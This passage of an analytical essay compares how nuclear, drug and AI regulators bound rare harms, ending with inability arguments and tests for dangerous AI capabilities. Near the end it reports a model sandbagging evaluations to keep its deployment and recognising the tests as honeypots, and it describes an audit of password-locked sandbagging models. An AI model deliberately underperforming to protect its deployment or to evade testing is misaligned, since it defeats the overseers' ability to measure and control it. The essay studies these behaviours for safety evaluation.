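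The tree has another dangerous branch. Suppose the steam-driven pump works, but its controls run on batteries that last eight hours, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that power is still off by then. The frequency of this sequence is 1/25 × 1/500 × 19/20 × 1/20, or 3.8 in a million per year, so it is almost four times as likely as the first. The operator would do better to buy longer-lasting batteries than a more reliable pump. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core, for every initiating event. In further stages of the assessment, analysts estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm.

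None of the inputs is known exactly, so analysts give each a range and have a computer draw values from the ranges thousands of times. Suppose each of the four numbers in the table could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell-shaped curve, as analysts usually assume, the result could be wrong by a factor of nine, and the 90% range for the first sequence runs from about 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 110,000. The average of the possible values is 2.4 in a million, well above the best guess of 1 in a million, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. The NRC's safety goals use averages for this type of calculation, which gives some weight to the possibility that the risk is much higher than the best guess. But the range reflects only the uncertainty in the numbers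 in the tree and doesn't account for accidents that nobody included.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which examined two American plants in detail. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

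The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended that regulators use it more, but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, partly because it used questionable statistics and because it is hard to estimate how often a shared cause will make several systems fail. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's overall estimate of risk as reliable.

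The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. American power reactors had run for less than 500 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown by then was below 2.5%. That suggests the estimate was too low, but a single event cannot show by how much.

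The study described how accidents could happen more accurately than it estimated how often they would. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island involved all three. The containment building also held, and very little radioactivity escaped. The study might have helped prevent the accident if regulators had acted on it sooner.

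### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had defences against a tsunami of up to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off its grid power. Less than an hour later a wave of about 14 metres flooded most of its diesel generators, along with switchboards and batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted.

TEPCO, the plant's owner, had assessed the risk of failures inside the plant but not the risk of tsunamis. In the invented example above, such a flood would disable the generators and batteries together and delay the return of power. If it came once in 1,000 years and nearly always led to a meltdown, it would add about 1 in 1,000 a year to a core damage frequency that the example put at a few in a million. More precise numbers for the generators and pumps would not have corrected this omission.

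The hazard was foreseeable. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. The company asked for further study and did not strengthen the plant's defences in time. Fukushima is therefore stronger evidence of an incomplete assessment and a poor response to a warning than of errors in the arithmetic.

The Fukushima accident also exposed a limit of the American safety goals, which count only deaths. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the accident, but radiation killed few people, if any, and the evacuation killed far more. A plant could meet both of the NRC's health goals and still have an unacceptable chance of making a region uninhabitable. In 2000 the NRC's staff considered a goal for limiting land contamination but advised against it, partly because they could not predict contamination well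 enough. After Fukushima the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance and leave the goals unchanged. A bounded claim covers only the harm it specifies, so regulators have to decide which harms matter before anyone calculates a probability.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The count depends partly on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima are treated as one event. These figures imply a rate between one event per 5,000 reactor-years and one per 2,000, which is two to five times the NRC's limit.

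With only three accidents, the gap is less conclusive than it looks. If every reactor had just met the limit of 1 in 10,000, the probability of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 8% to 19%. At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of 1 in 20,000, the probability falls to between 1% and 4%. At 1 in 100,000, a target the industry later adopted for new designs, it is at most 1 in 2,000. The record therefore rules out very low estimates for the world's reactors as a group, but is only weak evidence against the NRC's limit.

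*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, reported that almost all other studies of the historical record had found that probabilistic assessments dramatically underestimate the risk.

Defenders of the calculations reply that those reactors do not represent modern ones. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet type whose power could surge as its cooling water boiled, and it lacked a Western-style containment building. After Three Mile Island, American operators improved their training and control rooms. Assessments now commonly include earthquakes, floods and fires. An average over all these plants is a poor guide to the safety of a new reactor with better equipment, much as the crash rate of early jets is to that of a recent airliner.

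This reply explains much of the gap. It also makes the new estimates harder to check, because after each improvement, part of the past record can no longer be used to test them. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, but by the rule of three this shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years, or more than 700 years for all the reactors now operating worldwide. John Downer, the critic of aviation's calculations, has objected that experts protect the method's reputation by dismissing each accident as an exception. That seems fair when they blame an omitted hazard. Adding tsunamis to the assessment corrects that omission, but the next accident may begin with another hazard that analysts left out.

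### Practically eliminated accidents

Under the international nuclear safety standards written by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, designers must show that they have "practically eliminated" accident sequences that could lead to a large release of radioactivity, or to one so early that people nearby would have no time to escape. Regulators are prepared to accept a demonstration that the sequence is physically impossible or that, with a high level of confidence, it is extremely unlikely.

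The first way is like a patent examiner rejecting a perpetual motion machine. Hydrogen from a damaged core cannot explode without oxygen, so some reactors operate with their containment full of nitrogen. The claim depends on the nitrogen staying in and the air staying out, which operators can monitor. The second way makes a bounded claim in words instead of numbers. The definition sets no threshold for "extremely" unlikely or "high" confidence, so regulators still have to judge both.

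The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association warned in 2013 that designers cannot claim practical elimination just because a calculated probability falls below a cut-off, and that they should still add any reasonably practicable protection. Aviation's ban on single failures likewise prevents a favourable calculation from replacing a sound design. Practical elimination defines what a regulator will accept as proof, which answers the objection that nobody can prove a negative, but designers can apply it only to accident sequences they have identified.

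### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. The order did not change the Atomic Energy Act, so applicants still have to meet the standard of adequate protection, but the reforms have changed how they may do so.

The main new licensing route, Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, received final approval in March 2026. Applicants can still use the older routes instead, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Part 53 keeps a dose limit of 25 rem, roughly 80 years of natural background radiation, for the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For other events, it relies on measures of risk. Applicants can use a probabilistic risk assessment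 or another systematic method, and they propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels they intend to meet.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a group that favours nuclear power, concluded that the rule "does not reduce the burden of proof". Applicants must still identify what could go wrong and show that the design protects the public. But the rule does not write the 1986 health goals into law or give any other single definition of "safe enough", so applicants must now help define the standard as well as meet it. The institute expected most applicants to use the established benchmarks. The NRC has since published draft guidance, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on which measures its staff would accept. Developers of unusual reactors gain flexibility, but outsiders will find it harder to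 compare different plants' safety claims.

In October 2026, the NRC completed a second rule, which lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its safety systems work. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reported that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The reasoning is sound as long as applicants find those differences. For example, testing a reactor in a desert provides no evidence about how it would withstand flooding on a coast.

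The NRC has also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, announced in November 2026, under which the committee will concentrate on novel technology and significant safety issues. This should save time on familiar designs, but somebody has to decide which issues are significant before the independent experts look at them. Boeing's engineers got that kind of decision wrong when they graded a failure of MCAS as less than catastrophic.

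## Medicines: bounding harm in trials and watching after approval

Drug regulators have an advantage over nuclear regulators because they can have researchers give a drug to thousands of people, give a placebo or an older treatment to thousands more, and count how many in each group are harmed. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Congress passed the law after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

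No drug is harmless, so regulators call a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use in stated patients. They accept chemotherapy that destroys immune cells because the cancer would otherwise kill the patient, but they would reject the same drug for hay fever. The claim that a drug is safe is conditional, like the same claim about a food additive, but the harm regulators tolerate in a drug also depends on how much good it does.

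### No significant difference

Researchers usually call a difference between two groups "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned that a small trial can easily miss a large difference, so a new drug may cause heart attacks even if a trial finds no significant increase in them.

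One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. If one treatment had been better by an amount that mattered to doctors, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result. Two identical treatments would also produce a significant result 5% of the time, so the result could not distinguish the two possibilities. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

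The same mistake can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the combined results of all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise this because most of the trials looked negative.

Altman and Bland partly agreed with the objection, writing that "we can never prove the absence of a relation". But they advised readers to look at the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A regulator can compare the upper end of that range with a limit.

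### Choosing the largest acceptable harm

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable. The treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of this limit, called the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends such methods to biologists because an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it.

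Suppose an existing drug causes strokes in 2% of patients, and a regulator will accept a new one if it adds less than one percentage point. Three invented trials show how the two kinds of test differ:

| Patients in each group | Strokes on old drug | Strokes on new drug | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 (−1.7 to +1.7) |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 (−0.5 to +0.5) |
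| 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 | +0.3 (+0.1 to +0.5) |

The first trial finds no significant difference but fails the non-inferiority test, because the new drug could be adding 1.7 points. The second passes. The third also passes, even though it shows that the new drug causes more strokes, because the increase is smaller than the regulator's limit.

A margin also changes what a company gains from a small trial. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that enrolling fewer people makes a non-significant result more likely without making the treatments any more alike. If a company only had to avoid a significant difference, it could therefore succeed by running a poor trial, but it needs a large trial to exclude a margin.

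Statistics cannot determine what the margin should be, and losses that each fall within an acceptable margin can add up. If each of five successive drugs is 0.8 points worse than the one before, the last is 4 points worse than the original. A careless trial can also hide a difference between drugs, because if patients in both groups forget their pills, the groups will have similar results whatever the drugs do. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the trial would have detected a difference if there had been one.

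### The heart-rhythm rule

The ICH E14 guideline on heart rhythm requires that evidence. Drug regulators and companies wrote it through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can set off a fatal rhythm disturbance. The disturbance is usually too rare to count in a trial, so researchers measure the delay instead. It shows on an electrocardiogram as a lengthening of a part of the trace called the QT interval.

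The FDA's 2005 edition of *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* says it is difficult to tell when an effect is too small to matter. But drugs that lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the heart-rhythm disturbance. A study therefore counts as negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. The guideline describes this as "reasonable assurance" that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds. SB 1047 used the same phrase but gave no number.

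Suppose a study estimates an effect of 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2. The upper limit is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or 7.3, so the study is negative. With a standard error of 4, the same estimate has an upper limit of 10.6, so the study is positive. The company must then monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, but a positive result does not mean the drug is dangerous.

To check that the study can detect a small effect, researchers also give some volunteers a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study fails to detect the control's effect, its negative result for the new drug does not count.

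The FDA's updated advice, *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (October 2026), allows a company to omit the positive control if it has tested the drug at about twice the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach. An effect that matters at ordinary doses should be easier to see at that concentration. Reassuring laboratory and animal results can also make up for a missing control. If a company has neither these results nor a control, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. An upper limit below 10 milliseconds then supports only the weaker claim that the true effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds.

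### The diabetes limits

The FDA applied the same reasoning to heart attacks and strokes after a 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told companies to compare the rate of cardiovascular events on a new drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the drug's rate to the control group's had to be below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA said a best estimate of 1.5 for the ratio would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8.

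Stricter limits require much more data. If a drug does not change the risk, a company needs about 122 cardiovascular events across two equal groups to have a 90% chance of excluding a risk ratio of 1.8, about 611 to exclude 1.3, and about 4,600 to exclude 1.1. A drug that meets the 1.3 limit could still harm many people if it is widely used. If 2% of diabetic patients have a heart attack or stroke each year, a ratio just below 1.3 would mean almost 6,000 extra events a year per million patients.

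The trials did reveal a harm that the limits did not cover. In a trial of the drug saxagliptin with more than 16,000 patients, the upper limit for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 1.12, so the drug passed easily. But 3.5% of the patients taking it went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% of those on placebo. The FDA later added a warning.

By 2020, none of the trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, the kind caused by blocked blood flow, and some drugs had reduced cardiovascular risk. The FDA therefore withdrew the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. Its proposed replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), specifies how much data a company should collect, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in late-stage trials and 600 patients who already have cardiovascular disease. At an event rate of 2% a year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and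 as many in a comparison group would yield about 160 events, which is usually enough to exclude a ratio of 1.8 but not 1.3. The weaker requirement is reasonable for drugs that resemble the ones already tested, but the earlier results are much weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. The FDA's advisers therefore wanted it to base decisions about further trials on warning signs from each drug's own development.

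### How rare a harm trials can reveal

Most drugs reach the market after far smaller studies. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the American version of the ICH E1 guideline, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take a new drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. Under the guideline, seeing no serious reaction among those 100 gives reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year, the limit given by the rule of three.

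The guideline does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A reaction that affects 1 person in 1,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 1,500 people, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 14% chance. Even if a case appears, doctors may not realise that the drug caused it.

Many drugs fall short of these numbers. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the medicine before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If none of 333 people suffers a particular harm, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 110. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from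 2017 onwards.

### The rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and, according to WRVO (2012), killed more than 400,000 young children a year before vaccines arrived. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first American vaccine against it, RotaShield.

*Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the evidence then available from 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines. Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and a closer review found no sign that the vaccine was responsible. But with only six cases, the data were compatible with anything from about a quarter of the normal risk to about 100 times that risk. The manufacturer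 listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials encouraged doctors to report cases.

By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception in infants vaccinated with RotaShield. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine and began two large investigations. The investigators found that the risk rose to 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, and to 3 to 7 times after the second. The CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received it before it was licensed, so the trials might have contained one extra case. Without the vaccine, 1 infant in 2,000 to 3,000 develops intussusception in the first year of life, but on average no more than about 1 in 50,000 develops it in any two-week period. The investigators could identify the vaccine as the cause because the cases clustered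 soon after the first dose.

The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The CDC explained that the bowel obstruction was serious and that oral rehydration was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. A vaccine that was unsafe there could be safe, even with the same side effect, in a country where rotavirus killed a larger share of children. If it killed 1 child in 250, for example, a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 20 lives for every one or two bowel obstructions it caused.

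RotaShield's successors went through much larger trials. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) reported that trial data on 71,725 infants showed no significant risk of intussusception from Merck's RotaTeq within 42 days of vaccination. In the main trial, about 34,000 infants received the vaccine and as many received a placebo. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. None of the vaccine group's cases occurred within 42 days of the first dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. At RotaShield's level of risk, researchers would have expected three to seven extra cases. GlaxoSmithKline tested its vaccine, Rotarix, on about 63,000 infants and also found no increase.

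These trials made a repeat of RotaShield unlikely, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have added less than one case to the RotaTeq trial. WRVO reported that early surveillance of RotaTeq after approval also found no added risk. By 2014, larger American studies had found an added risk. *Intussusception and rotavirus vaccination*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives a current estimate of about 1 to 5 extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two vaccines, compared with 10 per 100,000 for RotaShield. The CDC kept recommending both vaccines because they prevent an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 hospital stays among American children each year and cause perhaps 40 to 120 cases of intussusception.

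### What emerges after approval

Regulators often learn of new risks after a drug goes on sale. Nicholas Downing and co-authors followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and 59 public safety communications, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. About a third of the drugs had at least one of these events.

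*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 560 drugs approved up to 2019. The FDA had taken at least one such action on 23% of them over a median of 12 years, but had withdrawn only 1.4% for safety reasons. These figures cover what the FDA noticed and acted on, so they may miss other harms. The first action took about eight times as long for rare-disease drugs, probably because few people take them, which makes problems harder to detect.

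The study also compared drugs approved before and after a 2007 law gave the FDA more power to demand safety studies. It found no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action, and AJMC reported this under the headline *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. But the confidence interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the data leave open whether the timelines changed. Treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference is the mistake Altman and Bland described 30 years earlier.

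Regulators sometimes approve a drug on weaker evidence if patients have few alternatives, on condition that the company continues to study it. Bouwman and colleagues found that European medicines with a conditional approval had been tested in a median of 487 people. The FDA's accelerated approval lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By 2025, the FDA had given 33 of them full approval for their original use, and 11 were no longer approved for that use. The FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding ordinary warnings, which the other two studies did not count. It had acted on 12 of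 the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39, perhaps because researchers find more harm when they look for it.

Other drugs are safe enough only if someone controls who takes them. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The safety claim depends on these controls as well as the drug, so the regulator also needs evidence that people follow the controls.

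If no warning or restriction is enough, the drug comes off the market. *US postmarketed drug removals* describes withdrawal as a judgment that the risk cannot be managed well enough for the approved use. Ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin, came off the European market in 2020 after a three-year trial found skin cancers in 3.3% of patients who used it and 0.4% of those who used another treatment.

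### What the method needs

Counting harms this way works best if the product stays the same for a long time, which AI models rarely do. American infants have received about 50 million doses of RotaTeq, according to CHOP, and all of them count towards one estimate because the vaccine has hardly changed.

Researchers also need to compare people who received the product with people who did not. Fewer than 13% of infants in the CDC's investigations had received RotaShield, so researchers had plenty of others to compare them with. An AI developer could assign users at random to a new model or an old one and count how often each gives bad medical advice. This comparison would not work for a pandemic that someone started with the new model's help, because the disease would spread to both groups.

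Finally, monitoring after approval works only if the harm shows up in small numbers before it becomes large. RotaShield injured infants one at a time, nearly all patients with intussusception recover with prompt treatment, and 15 reports were enough to stop the vaccine within a year. An AI catastrophe might give no such warning. Drug regulators can sometimes measure a substitute for the harm, as they do with the QT interval, but they trust that measurement because they have studied drugs that lengthened the interval and then caused the rhythm disturbance. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes from which to learn how much of a dangerous capability is too much.

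## Testing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so they have mostly tested models for the abilities needed to cause one. A model that cannot work out how to make a pathogen, even at its best, will not help a terrorist make one, however many people use it. This is an inability argument, in which the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it tries or someone asks it to. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compared it to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

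The argument replaces a claim about everything users might do with a claim about the model alone, which a developer can test before release. But "the model lacks this capability" is still a claim that something is absent.

### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues described the argument as one component of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed the component in detail for cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

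The developer begins by listing routes to harm. In the cyber template, each route combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer should at least test the easiest routes, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This assumption is less reliable for language models than for people, because models sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline to deal with them.

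Testers cannot safely ask a model to build a weapon or attack a power station, so they choose proxy tasks that require similar skills. The cyber template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same exercises. The model must not enable a non-expert to perform at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker.

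Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They use many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a long task), and fine-tune it on worked examples. If the attackers of concern are sophisticated, the template calls for testers to continue until further effort brings little improvement. Clymer and colleagues considered fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best evidence, because a model that still fails after training on correct solutions probably cannot do the task the way it was shown. Reinforcement learning provides weaker evidence, since it mostly strengthens successes the model already reaches by chance.

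If the model still fails, the developer has to show a margin of safety. The model should also fail at easier versions of the tasks, so that better scaffolding or further training after release is unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues gave GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a model with a large margin.

Each step depends on a further absence claim:

| Step | What the developer shows | Absence claim it depends on |
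|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Experts have listed the likely attacks | No easier route is missing from the list |
| Proxy tasks | The tasks need the same skills as the attacks | No model that fails the tasks could still help with an attack |
| Elicitation | Testers used the best methods they knew | No other method would get much more out of the model, and the model is not holding back |
| Failure | The model scored below the pass mark | No mistake in running or marking the test hid a success |
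| Margin | The model is far from the pass mark | No later improvement will close the gap |

A developer can support some of these claims by having outside experts review the list of attacks and a second team check the transcripts for marking errors. But the template leaves three claims as assumptions "unsupported by evidence". One, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two are that the developer has considered everything that could make the proxy tasks inadequate and that it has identified every important reason why elicitation might fall short, and either could be false. Fault trees for aircraft have a similar weakness, because they omit any shared cause that nobody thought of. Aircraft engineers, however, start from a short list of functions and can compare their analysis with decades of service.

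Goemans and colleagues also declined to set a numerical limit on cyber risk, because they thought nobody could yet connect test results to a probability of harm. Their argument therefore supports a claim that holds if its assumptions do, rather than a numerical limit like the one in a billion used for airliners. They suggested that developers might later attach a probability to each step, which would at least show readers where the argument is weakest.

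### What a failed test shows

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failed test shows only that the model did not complete the task with the prompts, tools and amount of effort used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that a success sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but a failure does not set an upper bound.

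The main example for this objection is old, but the jump in scores was very large. A benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, faults that let an attacker write data beyond the end of the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Researchers at Google then gave the same model better tools, including a debugger, in a project called Naptime. With these tools, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A developer who had set the danger threshold at 50% would have seen a margin of 45 points in the first test and none in the second, although nobody had retrained the model.

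Developers now test with much better tools, so a jump of that size from tools alone is probably less likely. But Barnett and Thiergart noted that even on benchmarks without sudden jumps, scores often improve steadily and significantly while the underlying model stays the same. A model that can do most parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing part during use, from documents in a user's prompt.

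Tests can sometimes support an upper bound on what a model can do, so the claim that they provide "no upper bound" is too strong if taken literally. Nobody seriously fears that GPT-2 will design a weapon, because it fails at far easier tasks and years of experiments by thousands of people have not changed that. How much a model's failure on a test counts as evidence depends on the test's detection power, which is the chance that it would reveal the capability if the model had it. Barnett and Thiergart argue more convincingly that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's best performance, so nobody knows the detection power. A developer can honestly report only that skilled people using stated methods could not get the model to do the task by a certain date. That claim becomes less reassuring as methods improve, so someone has to repeat the tests.

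A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability applies only to the model tested. To get some warning about the next model, developers look for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that ought to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart objected that a single advance could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability at once, or that the second could follow the first too quickly for the next round of tests to catch. Thorough testing of each finished model can partly make up for this when the danger is misuse, but it comes too late if a model could escape control while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

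### Eliciting more than an attacker could

For misuse, developers do not need to know everything a model could do. Attackers cannot use a capability they cannot draw out, so it is enough for the testers to get more out of the model than any attacker would. Clymer and colleagues made it a premise of the argument that the testers must be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model. The developer then has to work out who those people are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe.

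Barnett and Thiergart accepted this reply in principle. Testers inside a company can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. The company can withhold both options from a lone amateur with a chatbot subscription, so it can make a fairly strong case that its testers outperform that amateur. But Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the tests of 2024 met even this standard. They thought it extremely likely that those tests missed important routes to harm or drew out too little of the models' ability.

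The reply fails if attackers have the model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, or a thief steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model just as the testers did. They also have more time and can use tools invented after the tests. Goemans and colleagues observed that a developer cannot effectively take a published model offline, so the model's safety case has to cover a much longer period. Even a company that keeps its weights private needs evidence that nobody can steal them, because its comparison of testers with attackers depends on that.

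Well-funded states are a problem even if they don't have the model's weights. A state may employ better hackers than the developer and hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities to use as training examples. Because the state's abilities are secret, the developer cannot easily show that its own testers match them. Barnett and Thiergart thought this mattered less for models no better than human experts, because a state could use its own experts instead. It matters more if a model surpasses those experts or makes attacks possible on a scale that no staff could manage.

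The comparison with attackers is irrelevant if the danger is a model acting on its own initiative. Such a model doesn't need anyone to draw out its abilities, and it might use some that no tester had found. It might also have a reason to hide them during the test.

### Models that hold back

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Refusals can also lower a model's score without any deception, since a model trained to decline questions about pathogens will score badly on a test about pathogens. In its advice on third-party evaluations, OpenAI therefore asks testers to explain how they checked whether refusals had hidden a model's abilities. Testers can see a refusal in the transcript, but a deliberately wrong answer looks much like a mistake.

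In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag strategically, meaning deliberately underperform on tests to serve a goal. By 2026, testers had seen a commercial model do it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The model underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. This came to light through its written reasoning, where it also identified Apollo by name and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

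The UK AI Security Institute led an experiment on the harder case, in which the model gives no such explanation (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team of researchers prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these models had the hidden ability. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team then had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

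After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled the other three models as sandbagging. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

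Training worked better than that score suggests. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, which made it hard to tell which models were. But an inability argument requires only an accurate estimate of what the model can do, so testers do not need to know whether a low score came from concealment or poor prompting. They can train every model on correct demonstrations before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for the short term.

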